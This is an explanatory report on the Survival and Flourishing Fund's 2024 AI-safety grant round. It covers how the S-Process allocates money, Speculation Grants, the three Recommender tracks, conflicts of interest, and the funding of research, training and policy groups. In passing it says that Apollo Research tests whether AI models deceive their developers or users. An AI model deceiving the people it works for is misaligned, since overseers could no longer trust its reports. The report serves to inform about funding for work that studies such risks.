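# The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 Grant Round and the Matching Pledges That Followed

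## How the 2024 round worked

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) advises a small number of wealthy donors, chiefly the Estonian programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, on which organisations to support. Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype, gives mostly to AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing catastrophic harm. In 2024 SFF ran one general grant round with Tallinn as its only Funder, the person who provides the money and has the final say on each grant. Tallinn and twelve evaluators, whom SFF calls Recommenders, recommended $19.01 million for 80 recipients.

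The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls itself a "virtual fund". It collects applications, finds people to assess them and publishes the results, and other bodies then pay out the money. Charities are usually paid from a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity from which a donor proposes gifts. Companies are paid by a sister firm, Survival and Flourishing Corp. The researcher Andrew Critch established SFF with Jaan Tallinn's support. It started in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity Critch had co-founded, which had received the money from Tallinn.

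Until 2023 SFF ran two rounds a year, and Tallinn sometimes had co-funders. The best known is Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur. His name first appears in SFF's full grant list in early 2020 and last appears in the second round of 2021, so he was not a listed funder in 2024. *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* (2021) relayed the call for that last round, which named both men as funders and estimated funding of $8-12 million. McCaleb funded a single grant of $250,000 in that round. Tallinn then funded three rounds alone, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, joined him for the second round of 2023.

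It is unclear why SFF went down to one general round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2024) gives no reason. An SFF text quoted in *Division*, an entry in the online reference work Longterm Wiki, mentions "at least one" round for 2024, so SFF may not have settled the number in advance. SFF later told applicants that a round takes six to eight months. Two a year would be hard to fit in, which may be why SFF ran only one, but this is a guess.

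The single round in 2024 was smaller than the two 2023 rounds combined. The entries for the first 2023 round alone add up to about $20 million. For the second, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) reported $9.16 million, or $18.78 million including Lightspeed Grants, a parallel programme to which Tallinn was also the largest donor.

### From stated values to grants

SFF allocates money through the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". Each Recommender draws a marginal utility function for each applicant, a curve showing the value of one more dollar at each level of funding. The curve cannot rise as funding increases. In earlier rounds, Recommenders drew each curve by setting the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the bend between those two points. The Funder draws the same kind of curve for each Recommender, showing the value of letting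 that Recommender direct one more dollar.

Software then allocates the money in small steps, which were $1,000 each in earlier rounds. Each step uses one Recommender's curves and gives the money to the applicant whose next dollar has the highest value on them, given what each applicant has already received from everyone. That applicant's next dollar is then worth a little less in later steps.

The first run of the simulation was only a draft. Recommenders then compared evaluations, voted on which disagreements to discuss in meetings, changed their curves and ran the simulation again. They repeated this until the last meeting, when their inputs became final. Tallinn could then make some adjustments, and he could also fund things the process had not endorsed.

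A small case shows the arithmetic. Suppose one Recommender has $160,000 to allocate between two applicants. X's first dollar is worth 10, and the value falls evenly to 0 at $200,000. Y's first dollar is worth 6, and the value falls evenly to 0 at $120,000. The first $80,000 all goes to X, because X's next dollar is worth more than 6 until that point. From there the two are level, and since both curves fall at the same rate (one point per $20,000), the other $80,000 splits evenly. X ends with $120,000 and Y with $40,000, and the next dollar to either would be worth exactly 4. In symbols, if *v* is the value at which the money runs out:

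20,000 × (10 − *v*) + 20,000 × (6 − *v*) = 160,000, so *v* = 4.

Doubling every value the Recommender assigns would not change the grants, because only the ratios between the values matter. But an applicant with a credible plan for spending more gets a larger grant, even if the Recommender values its first dollar no more highly. If Y persuades the Recommender that it could use $240,000, with the first dollar still worth 6, its curve falls half as fast and its grant rises to about $53,000.

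Suppose a second Recommender also has $160,000 and values Y as the first does, but sees no value in X. The second Recommender values a third applicant, Z, as much as the first values X, and the first sees no value in Z. X and Z each get about $133,000, while Y, the only applicant both Recommenders value, gets about $53,000. The second Recommender's zero for X does not reduce X's grant, because a low valuation is not subtracted from a high one. Opponents can stop a grant only by persuading its champion or the Funder.

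In its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), the Survival and Flourishing Fund describes a system built to favour things that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund" and warns against reading the grants as the group's average opinion. Consistent with that design, 54 of the 80 recipients got money from only one of the round's three panels of Recommenders. The Charter Cities Institute received $119,000 even though more than one Recommender publicly disendorsed the grant.

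The Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated extra evaluator, counteracts this tendency. Its curve for each applicant is the equally weighted average of all the real Recommenders' curves. In the example, the average value of a first dollar is 5 for X and Z and still 6 for Y, so Y now comes first. If the average controlled the whole $320,000, Y would get $80,000 and X and Z $120,000 each, which shifts money from the two applicants with one enthusiastic Recommender each to the one with broad, moderate support.

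In 2024 the simulated Recommender directed $1.69 million, about 9% of the total, so the correction was mild. But three recipients, The Future Society, Pour Demain and History Lab, got nothing from any of the three panels and between $27,000 and $97,000 each from the average.

### The new entry requirement

A new rule in 2024 required applicants to request a Speculation Grant, a smaller and faster grant made before the round ends. The Speculation Grants programme had started around January 2022, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022) announced in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* that he had $200,000 of Tallinn's money to direct. By February 2025, about 40 people, called Speculators, were directing these grants with a combined budget of some $20 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*.

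A Speculation Grant counts against whatever the round later recommends. If an applicant has already received *Y* dollars and the round recommends *Z*, the applicant gets a further *Z* − *Y*, or nothing if *Y* is larger. The applicant never has to pay back any excess.

Speculators are also scored on their grants. Suppose a Speculator with a $200,000 budget directs $50,000 to an applicant. After the round, that grant is worth $33,000 according to the Recommenders' curves, measured against the most valuable dollar in the round. Tallinn decides how much to put back into the Speculators' budgets overall. If that works out to three times the measured value, this Speculator gets $99,000 back and has $249,000 to direct. None of this money is personal income. Speculators who want a bigger budget therefore have an incentive to find applicants whom the next set of Recommenders will rate highly.

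The 2024 rule also gave Speculators influence over which applications were reviewed, because the Recommenders would at least skim any application that had a Speculation Grant. Applicants had until 1 July to submit everything, and Speculators had until 17 July to make grants that would count for the round. Many of these grants seem to have been meant more to secure a review than to meet an urgent need. Of the 71 recipients that had a Speculation Grant, 40 had exactly $10,000 or $20,000. Longview Philanthropy, for example, got a $10,000 Speculation Grant and then a recommendation of $522,000.

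The other nine recipients had no Speculation Grant, although SFF had told applicants that one was a prerequisite. In the same announcement, SFF told Recommenders that they could evaluate applications without one and could also solicit applications themselves. A Speculation Grant therefore guaranteed that an application would be read, and applicants without one needed a Recommender to take an interest.

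Someone on the panel for the Fairness Track, one of two new strands of the round, evidently used the exception for Recommenders. Eight of the nine organizations involved received Fairness Track money, including Brown University's AI Governance Lab and the British legal charity JUSTICE. They received $1.87 million from that track, over four-fifths of everything it gave. The ninth, History Lab, received only the simulated Recommender's money. SFF had asked Speculators to keep the aims of the new tracks in mind, but judging by these numbers, they mostly passed over the applicants that the Fairness panel liked best. Without the exception, the track would have had to spend its money very differently.

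### Three tracks

Before 2024, each round had one group of Recommenders. In 2024, SFF renamed the existing arrangement the Main Track and added a Freedom Track and a Fairness Track, each with its own three Recommenders. Applicants could flag themselves for one of the new tracks, but all three groups looked at every eligible application.

SFF gave a political reason for the split in its application announcement. It wrote that some values currently have mostly left-leaning or mostly right-leaning champions, and that a panel that needs bipartisan agreement will tend to neglect those values even where everyone would benefit. SFF considers freedom and fairness two such values. It calls a society fair when morally arbitrary facts do not avoidably determine people's life chances, and free when people can pursue their own goals without fear of arbitrary interference from the powerful. AI could help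 or harm both. Separate panels would let strong proponents of each value apply to people who share it. SFF added that it did not intend either track as general support for one side of politics.

SFF said it wanted the Freedom Track to support work on free speech, on privacy, property and other individual liberties, and on the sovereignty of self-governing territories, so that different places could try different rules for technology. It wanted the Fairness Track to support work on the global majority's share in the benefits and risks of AI, on monopolistic practices among developers, on discrimination, and on wider representation in AI governance.

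This reasoning is in some tension with the S-Process itself, which already lets one enthusiast secure a grant without bipartisan consensus. A separate panel therefore adds little protection for minority views once people who hold them are taking part. The tracks brought those people in and set aside a budget for them. The Fairness panel in particular chose differently from the others, and nine of its 14 recipients got nothing from either of the other panels.

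Six of the twelve Recommenders agreed to be named. The blogger Scott Alexander, Benjamin Todd, who writes about careers and AI, and Deger Turan, who works on forecasting, served on the Main Track. The AI ethicist Nell Watson and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz served on the Freedom Track, and the AI policy researcher Irene Solaiman served on the Fairness Track. The anonymous Recommenders were three on the Main Track, one on the Freedom Track and two on the Fairness Track. SFF draws up a list of candidates with the Funder and invites people from it, so the panels reflect Tallinn's choice of advisers.

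### The totals

SFF had expected to distribute between $5 million and $15 million. The Main and Freedom Tracks both went over their estimates.

| Source of the recommendation | Recommenders | Estimate | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | $3-10 million | $11.78 million |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $1-3 million | $3.29 million |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $1-3 million | $2.26 million |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | simulated | none given | $1.69 million |
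| Total (parts do not add exactly, because of rounding) | 12 | $5-15 million | $19.01 million |

Of the $19.01 million, recipients already had $3.99 million through Speculation Grants, and $15.02 million was still to come. SFF expected recipients to get $19.86 million in total. The extra $0.85 million comes from seven recipients who had received more in Speculation Grants than the round recommended for them and kept the larger sum. More than half of the excess went to a philosophy and AI lab at the Australian National University, which had received $480,000 in Speculation Grants against a recommendation of $32,000. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute had received $260,000 against a recommendation of $53,000.

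These gaps are the clearest sign in the results of how much two sets of SFF's evaluators could disagree about the same applicant. The amount a recipient received is the larger of the two figures in the announcement, not their sum.

### SFF's other grants in 2024

The general round accounted for slightly less than half of the money that went through SFF that year. A separate round funded work on flexible hardware-enabled governors ("FlexHEGs"), which are safeguards built into or around AI chips that could enforce rules about how people use the chips. SFF lists nine grants from this round, totalling about $4.1 million. It was the only 2024 round in which Tallinn had co-funders. He paid $2.7 million, the Future of Life Institute $1 million and the biotechnology entrepreneur Blake Borgeson $0.4 million.

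A larger sum, about $16.6 million over 28 grants, went through the Initiative Committee. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* page, the committee is a small group of Tallinn, the SFF advisers Andrew Critch and Eric Rogstad, and two to five anonymous voters, who approve or reject each proposal. Instead of taking applications, the committee thinks of something it wants to exist, or someone it wants to support, and approaches potential recipients itself.

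The committee gave $4 million, nearly a quarter of its 2024 money, to Mila, the Quebec AI institute, for a programme called Safe AI for Humanity. That is well over twice the largest grant in the general round. The committee also gave $1 million to the Signal Foundation, which runs the encrypted messaging service, and put $900,000 into prototypes of the chip safeguards, in addition to the FlexHEG round.

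Several organisations received money from both the round and the committee. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, received $513,500 from the round and $1.72 million in general support from the committee. The AI Policy Institute received $142,000 from the round and $300,000 from the committee. A low figure in the round's results is therefore weak evidence that Tallinn thought little of an organisation, because the committee may have been supporting it all along.

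### Conflicts of interest

Recommenders tend to know the people who apply. In earlier rounds, they declared their conflicts at the start and the group voted on each one. A Recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but otherwise stayed out of the discussion and could not allocate money to it. Because of how the S-Process works, this restriction does little harm to an applicant as long as another Recommender likes it. SFF did not publish a list of recusals with the 2024 results. Recommenders may publish their own curves if they protect their colleagues' anonymity and applicants' privacy.

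A person can also be both a Recommender and a Speculator. Mowshowitz, Turan, Watson and Solaiman were all on SFF's list of Speculators as of February 2025. When SFF scores the Speculation Grants of someone who is also a Recommender, it leaves out that person's own valuations so that nobody can inflate their own budget. This would not stop a Recommender from highly valuing an applicant they had funded as a Speculator in the round itself.

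Mowshowitz also received $200,000 from the Initiative Committee in 2024. SFF's entry calls the payment an "unconditional gift" and gives no further explanation and no date beyond the year, so it could have come before, during or after the Recommenders' work. The gift gave one of Tallinn's advisers a financial tie to him, which matters more for how independent the advice was than for who got the grants, since the money did not come out of the round and gave Mowshowitz no stake in any particular application. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), Mowshowitz and Watson served on the Freedom Track again the following year, and Solaiman returned to the Fairness Track.

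## Grants to technical AI safety research and to the field's training and infrastructure

SFF publishes no breakdown of the 2024 round by field, so this report groups the 80 recipients by main activity. Some do more than one kind of work.

| Field | Recipients | Recommended | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI policy, law and communication | 31 | $8.6 million | 45% |
| Technical AI safety research | 23 | $5.6 million | 29% |
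| Training and infrastructure | 14 | $3.2 million | 17% |
| Work outside AI | 12 | $1.6 million | 8% |

Policy got about 50% more than technical research, and sorting the recipients differently would probably not change which got more. The Center for AI Safety, Palisade Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are counted here as research groups but also try to influence policy or public opinion. Moving all three to policy would widen the gap, to about $10.4 million for policy and $3.8 million for technical research.

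Thirteen recipients received more than $500,000 each, and together received 49% of the total. Seven of them worked in research or in training and infrastructure. The median recommendation was about $143,500.

### Technical research

The Main Track supplied about $2.9 million of the research money, the Fairness Track $1.3 million, the Freedom Track just under $0.8 million, and the Synthetic Mean Recommender the rest. The table shows the eleven largest research recipients and what they received later, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's full grant list. The other twelve recipients received about $1.1 million in total.

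| Recipient | Main source in 2024 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | Main | $1,146,000 | $289,000 | $492,000 |
| Palisade Research | Main | $586,000 | $1,133,000 | $1,842,000 |
| AI Objectives Institute | Fairness | $538,000 | none | $312,000 |
| FAR AI | Main | $383,000 | $919,000 | $875,000 |
| Emma Pierson's group, UC Berkeley | Fairness | $365,000 | none | none in Pierson's name |
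| Timaeus | Main | $343,000 | $276,000 | $829,000 |
| Basis Research Institute | Fairness | $296,000 | none | none |
| Apollo Research | Main | $251,000 | none | $315,000 |
| Topos Institute | Freedom | $213,000 | $220,000 | $643,000 |
| METR | Main | $204,000 | $548,000 | $2,201,000 |
| Alignment Research Center | Main | $197,000 | none | none |

The 2025 and 2026 figures include money that depended on the recipient raising donations elsewhere. More money was also available in those years. SFF recommended $34.33 million in 2025 and expected its 2026 rounds to distribute $20-40 million. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, joined Tallinn as a Funder in 2026.

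Two Recommenders published their opinions of recipients around the end of the round. Todd, who had served on the Main Track, wrote *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, and Mowshowitz (2024), from the Freedom Track, wrote *The Big Nonprofits Post*. Both wrote for potential donors, and Mowshowitz left out charities when there was nothing helpful to say about them, so the comments lean favourable.

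The grants also rest on quick evaluations. Mowshowitz (2024), in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, described having well over 100 charities to evaluate and reading most applications only once. Even favoured applicants mostly got no more than an hour on the phone. Mowshowitz was most confident when a trusted person could vouch for a project, and conceded that this favours insiders.

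Much of Todd's reasoning was about Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It supplied more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety and had recently stopped funding several kinds of work. Todd estimated that groups doing such work faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in SFF's round.

#### Evaluations and demonstrations

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests whether the most advanced AI models have dangerous capabilities. Apollo Research runs similar tests, focused on whether models deceive their developers or users. Palisade Research builds demonstrations of AI capabilities for officials and other decision-makers. The Center for AI Safety does research and advocacy and works to bring people into the field. Nearly all of this funding came from the Main Track.

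The Freedom Track gave METR $2,000, the clearest case of a small grant to a group that the Recommenders admired. Mowshowitz thought METR's work was great, but its budget was on its way to exceeding SFF's, and he wanted to save money for groups that would struggle to find another backer. METR then found major funding elsewhere, and Mowshowitz listed its remaining need as "None Whatsoever". Todd was more concerned, because METR's computing budget was growing very fast and Open Philanthropy, which advises Good Ventures, had not funded it recently.

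Todd also thought Apollo could use more funding. It had a budget in the millions and got about $250,000, less than half of the $643,000 it had received in the second 2023 round.

Palisade got all of its $586,000 from the Main Track. The Freedom Track gave it nothing, although Mowshowitz called its approach understudied and put it in the highest of three confidence levels. The Main Track's support may have made more money seem unnecessary, so a panel giving nothing is poor evidence that it disapproved.

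The Center for AI Safety received $1,146,000 in the round, including $1,050,000 from the Main Track. Todd credited the center and its political arm with some of the bigger successes in AI policy, noted that Open Philanthropy was not funding them, and thought they could use more than SFF had given. The Initiative Committee gave the center another $1.3 million in 2024, so the round supplied less than half of the center's SFF funding that year.

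#### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside trained AI models. Timaeus, which studies how a model's internal structure forms during training, got $343,000, all from the Main Track. In judging Timaeus, Mowshowitz relied on praise from established researchers and admitted to being "not so great at evaluating papers directly". Decode Research, which makes tools for interpretability research, got $133,000. Simplex got $74,000, nearly all of it from the simulated average. Mowshowitz was comfortable backing Simplex but rated it below Timaeus.

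FAR AI does interpretability and other safety research, and it was one of only three recipients in the round to get money from all three tracks. Todd wrote that Good Ventures funded technical groups like FAR AI but was probably underfunding the area, partly because of trouble hiring people to assess it.

The Freedom Track gave little to any of these groups. Mowshowitz had decided that direct research support was not a high enough priority for a limited budget, partly because other donors could easily see its merits.

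#### Mathematical theory

Obscure work appealed to Mowshowitz for the opposite reason. Some researchers doubt that anyone can make today's AI models reliably safe, and they are looking for a mathematical account of goal-directed systems that would help them build something more predictable. Their field is called agent foundations, and Todd listed most of it among the work that Open Philanthropy considered below its funding bar.

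The Freedom Track paid all of the $213,000 for the Topos Institute, which works on mathematics for AI safety, and the $103,000 for research led by the mathematician Sam Eisenstat. Mowshowitz expected the Topos work to fail in the end, but thought the possible gain was large and the risk of harm very low. The same panel recommended $53,000 for the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, which looks for a mathematical basis for ethics. Mowshowitz had seen signs that the project was "rather bonkers", but also strong endorsements from trusted people.

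The main exception to this pattern was the Alignment Research Center. Its work is also theoretical, but it received $142,000 of its $197,000 from the Main Track. Mowshowitz called the center a safe bet for donors with no particular researcher in mind.

#### Social effects of machine learning

The Fairness Track gave well over half its money to research, most of it on how AI systems affect people or could serve them better. The AI Objectives Institute, which develops tools for collective decision-making, got $419,000 from the track and $119,000 from the simulated average. Pierson, a computer scientist who uses machine learning to study inequality and health care, got $365,000. Basis, a non-profit that builds software for reasoning about cause and effect, got $296,000. The track also gave $163,000 to the Machine Learning for Socio-technical Systems Lab at the University of Rhode Island and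 $38,000 to Vanderbilt University.

There is little public explanation of why these grants were made. Neither Todd nor Mowshowitz discussed Pierson, Basis or the AI Objectives Institute, and SFF's announcement does not include the Fairness Track's reasons. Of the five recipients, only the AI Objectives Institute clearly later received another grant of comparable size. SFF's 2026 list includes $297,000 for a Berkeley project called HealthcareAI, which could be Pierson's, but the entry does not name a researcher.

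A related group, the Meaning Alignment Institute, got its $145,000 from the Freedom Track. It works on ways to find out what people value and build that into AI systems.

The remaining research recipients were AGI Inherent Non-Safety ($135,000), a Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative collaboration called BERI-DMIP ($66,000), the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group ($64,000), MIRI ($54,000) and the philosophy and AI lab at the Australian National University ($32,000), though the lab kept a much larger Speculation Grant.

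### Four research groups after 2024

All of these grants were for general support, which recipients can spend on any of their work, so nobody can trace a particular result to the 2024 money. The later rounds show how much an organisation's funding could change from one set of evaluators to the next.

MIRI's funding from the round rose from $54,000 in 2024 to $1,607,000 in 2025. In 2024, Mowshowitz thought that MIRI's needs exceeded a single Recommender's budget and that other donors could readily understand its cause. A small grant could still signal approval. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Freedom Track's Recommenders had $13.99 million to give in 2025, up from $3.29 million in 2024, and they supplied $1,561,000 of MIRI's total. Most of the total depended on MIRI raising money from others.

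The Main Track's Recommenders gave MIRI only $46,000 that year. Two of the six, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, led MIRI, and SFF's usual conflict rules would have kept them from allocating money to it.

By then MIRI was doing more advocacy than research. It had dissolved its agent foundations team and was campaigning for an international agreement to halt AI progress. In 2025 Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025) called the book "at least a modest success on its own terms". SFF's 2026 list includes no grant to MIRI itself. SFF gives no reason, and MIRI may not have applied.

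The recommendation for the Center for AI Safety fell from $1,146,000 to $289,000. The center had already received $433,911 in Speculation Grants and kept that larger sum, so its funding fell less than the recommendation did. Mowshowitz still had high confidence in the center and credited it with policy work that was not public. None of the Main Track's named Recommenders from 2024 served on that track in 2025, so new evaluators may explain part of the drop. The center's total rose to $492,000 in 2026.

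METR was seeking funding again by late 2025. Mowshowitz had seen no need for donations a year earlier, but he now put METR's funding need in the top category and called the organization the "gold standard" for outside tests of dangerous capabilities. SFF's recommendations for METR rose from $204,000 to $2,201,000 in two years.

Grants to another small recipient, the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group in Prague, also rose steeply, from $64,000 in 2024 to $706,000 in 2025 and $1,580,000 in 2026. Most of the 2024 grant came from the simulated average. The group studies how large numbers of AI systems and people might interact. Between the 2024 and 2025 rounds it published *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper on how people could lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government. The 2025 funding matched a Recommender's published opinion unusually closely: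 Mowshowitz cited the paper and reported ranking the group very highly, and the Freedom Track's Recommenders supplied $689,000 of the total.

### Training and infrastructure

The Main Track paid for 87% of the training and infrastructure grants, and the Fairness Track paid for none. The largest, $639,000, went to MATS Research, which pairs people new to AI safety research with experienced mentors. Apart Research, which runs hackathons (short, intensive research events) and a mentoring programme, got $294,000. Both grants came entirely from the Main Track.

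The two Recommenders disagreed on whether the field needed more training programmes. Todd thought MATS had a strong track record and could use money to host more fellows, though each additional place would probably be worth less than the last. Mowshowitz agreed that MATS did its job very well but saw no shortage of talent except for leaders and managers. With so many good organisations short of money, training more people to work in them seemed to him a poor use of funds. On Apart, he doubted that AI safety was the kind of problem hackathons could help with.

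Both positions have some merit. Money was the tighter constraint in 2024, but training people takes years, and funding can grow faster than that. By 2025 Mowshowitz had changed his view somewhat, expecting staff at OpenAI and Anthropic to become large donors as they became able to sell their shares. SFF's support for MATS nonetheless fell to $289,000 that year, and neither MATS nor Apart has an entry for 2026.

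#### Grants to other grantmakers

Two of the largest grants in this group went to organizations that make grants themselves. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund received $530,000, which it passes on to AI safety projects, usually in grants in the low six figures. Longview Philanthropy received $522,000. It advises people who give more than $1 million a year and makes some grants of its own, but according to Mowshowitz it was seeking money for its donor conferences at the time. The grant was for general support, so Longview may have spent it on the conferences.

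Mowshowitz refused to fund regranting organizations from within the round because a Recommender could send the money straight to worthy projects. But SFF is poorly suited to making small grants and grants to individuals, which smaller funds can handle. For that reason, Todd suggested the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and Manifund to donors. Manifund, which lets chosen individuals direct donations, received $90,000 in the round. Because some recipients regrant their money, SFF's results do not show where all of Tallinn's money ended up.

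The other recipients in this group were smaller:

- The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university researchers, got $126,000.
- Talos Network, which places fellows in policy organisations, got $123,000.
- Rethink Priorities, a research body that also receives grants on behalf of other projects, got $99,000.
- Impact Academy, which was training AI safety researchers in India, got $72,000.
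- The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, which makes forecasting tools, got $62,000.
- The Foresight Institute, which runs fellowships and events and makes grants, got $51,000.
- CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, got $48,000.
- AI Safety Info, which explains the subject to the public, was recommended $47,000 and kept a Speculation Grant of $60,000.

#### Lightcone Infrastructure

Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum, and Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley. The Main Track supplied $439,000 of Lightcone's $513,500. Mowshowitz had a conflict of interest as a board member of the Center for Applied Rationality, Lightcone's former parent organization.

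Todd judged LessWrong a cost-effective way to build the movement, but thought the value of Lighthaven depended more on how much a donor cares about the Bay Area's rationality community, the network of people around LessWrong. Good Ventures had stopped funding that community. Mowshowitz explained that a lawsuit against Lightcone by the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX had also made fundraising very difficult until the parties settled.

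SFF's $513,500 grant covered only a small part of what Lightcone Infrastructure needed. Lightcone expected to spend about $3 million over the next 12 months and had about $200,000 in the bank, according to its fundraising appeal of 30 November 2024, *the lightcone is nothing without its people*. The full grant would have paid for roughly two months, but Lightcone had already received $420,000 of it as Speculation Grants, so the round itself added $93,500, or about 3% of the year's budget.

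Other donors filled the gap. Lightcone Infrastructure reported a year later that its net spending in 2025 was $3.1 million, almost exactly what it received in donations. About $1 million of that was mortgage interest held over from 2024 on Lighthaven. Lighthaven nearly covered its own running costs by renting out space, and most of the remaining spending went to LessWrong and other projects.

LessWrong had almost twice as many users in 2025 as in 2024. Lightcone also built the website for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress by the AI Futures Project, another 2024 recipient. The scenario drew more than nine million views, and in a fundraising appeal Lightcone claimed about 30% of the credit for its impact. Lightcone was not certain that all the attention had done good.

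SFF recommended $1,311,000 for Lightcone in 2025 and about $3.7 million in 2026, the largest total on that year's list. Moskovitz supplied $3,011,000 of the 2026 money, less than two years after Todd named Lightcone among the groups that Moskovitz's foundation would no longer fund.

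## Grants to AI policy, law and journalism, and to work outside AI

The Main Track supplied $5.6 million of the $8.6 million for AI policy, law and communication, and 45% of the Main Track's share went to two organisations, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in Washington and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London. The rest of the $8.6 million came from the Freedom Track ($1.3 million), the Fairness Track ($0.9 million) and the Synthetic Mean Recommender ($0.8 million).

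The table shows the twelve largest of these grants and what the same recipients got later, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The amounts again include money that depended on outside donations.

| Recipient | Kind of work | Main source in 2024 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Lobbying | Main | $1,621,000 | $772,000 | none |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Advice to government | Main | $1,083,000 | $565,000 | $1,082,000 |
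| Safe AI Forum | Dialogue with China | Main | $580,000 | none | none |
| Tarbell Fellowship | Journalism | Main | $520,000 | $783,000 | $807,000 |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Think tank | Main | $518,000 | $777,000 | $1,039,000 |
| AI Futures Project | Scenarios and forecasts | Freedom | $505,000 | $2,035,000 | $1,305,000 |
| Simon Institute for Longterm Governance | Advice to diplomats | Main | $364,000 | $400,000 | $281,000 |
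| Brown University AI Governance Lab | University research | Fairness | $326,000 | none | none |
| Center for AI Policy | Lobbying | Main | $288,000 | closed | closed |
| AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme, Cambridge | University research | Fairness | $280,000 | none | none |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | Litigation | Main | $278,000 | $150,000 | $1,012,000 |
| JUSTICE | Law reform | Fairness | $258,000 | none | none |

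The Fairness Track paid for all of the Brown and JUSTICE grants and most of the Cambridge one. None of the three grantees has appeared on SFF's list since, and SFF does not say whether they applied again.

### Lobbying in Washington

The Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. Its grant was the largest of the round, but Speculators had already advanced $1,120,000 of it, so the round itself added about $500,000. The Initiative Committee gave the Action Fund another $1 million in 2024.

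US tax rules make it hard for organisations that mainly lobby to raise money. Donors cannot deduct gifts to them, and many foundations and donor-advised funds cannot give to them at all. According to *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, a former employee's account of the Center for AI Policy's closure, these limits make about 38% of American giving unavailable to such groups, and advocacy gets less than 3% of AI safety funding. SFF gave a larger share, with $2.1 million, or 11% of the round, going to four American recipients that mainly lobby or campaign (the Action Fund, the Center for AI Policy, the AI Policy Institute and Encode Justice).

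#### The Center for AI Policy

SFF granted the Center for AI Policy $288,000 in 2024. Private donors and Lightspeed Grants had provided its first funding. According to *Introducing the Center for AI Policy*, its founders planned to be explicit with politicians about the risk of human extinction and wanted governments to be able to stop unsafe AI development for several years if necessary. The center closed in 2025, after its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, appealed for donations and warned that it would have to shut down unless it raised more money within 30 days.

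In two years the staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional staffers. They drafted a bill that would have required licences and independent audits for advanced AI, and they persuaded three congressional offices to change their draft bills. The former employee concedes that nobody really knows how much difference this made.

In the same account, the former employee blames both the center and its funders for the closure. The center hired too quickly and put people in jobs that did not suit them, and two members of the founding team left early. The former employee argues that funders also held advocacy to an unreasonably high standard, but exempts SFF from much of this criticism because it made "multiple bets" on the center and other advocacy groups.

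Funders had reason to be cautious, because clumsy advocacy can make AI safety a partisan cause or lock in bad rules, while a failed research project usually wastes only the money. The former employee replies that AI was going to become a political issue anyway, and that the center had built relationships with offices in both parties. This is a good argument for funding careful lobbyists, but a weaker one for funding this group, whose hiring mistakes would make a funder doubt its judgment.

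People who want faster AI development object to donors paying for policy work at all. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) recounts their argument that AI sceptics were influencing the Biden administration and Democratic congressional staff, at times without the officials realising it. One example was a fellowship, backed by Open Philanthropy, that paid for people to work on AI in Senate offices. But the former employee points out that AI companies can hire large numbers of former congressional staff as lobbyists, which safety groups cannot afford to do. The complaint about hidden influence applies more to fellowships inside government than to the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied in its own name.

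#### Other American groups

The Foundation for American Innovation is a right-leaning technology think tank, so supporting it may reduce the risk of AI safety becoming a left-wing cause. It received $388,000 from the Main Track and $66,000 from the Freedom Track.

The AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI and takes the results to politicians, had one of the steepest rises in funding of any recipient. In 2024 it got $142,000, all from the Freedom Track. In 2025 SFF recommended $1,635,000, the second-largest total of that round. SFF attributes $958,000 of that to the Main Track's Recommenders; the 2024 Main Track Recommenders had given the institute nothing. The increase is smaller, a little under fourfold, if the Initiative Committee's $300,000 from 2024 is included. The institute has no entry for 2026.

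Encode, formerly Encode Justice, began as a student movement. Its funding rose from $50,000 to $516,000 in 2025, when nearly all of it came from the Freedom Track's Recommenders. The Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns for AI companies to keep their promises, received $31,000 in 2024 and nothing since. OpenAI subpoenaed both groups for documents in 2025 in connection with its legal dispute with Elon Musk.

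### Advice to governments and dialogue with China

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience advises the British government on extreme risks, including those from AI and biology. The Simon Institute does similar work with diplomats at the United Nations. The Main Track supplied almost all of the money for these two grants and for the grants to two national groups, Langsikt in Norway ($199,000) and Good Ancestors Policy in Australia ($171,000).

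The Future Society, Pour Demain and SaferAI, three groups with a strong European focus, depended on the simulated average instead. SaferAI got $72,000 of its $95,000 that way.

The Freedom Track preferred smaller research and policy outfits:

- AI Standards Lab and Holtman Systems Research, which help write technical standards for AI, got $184,000.
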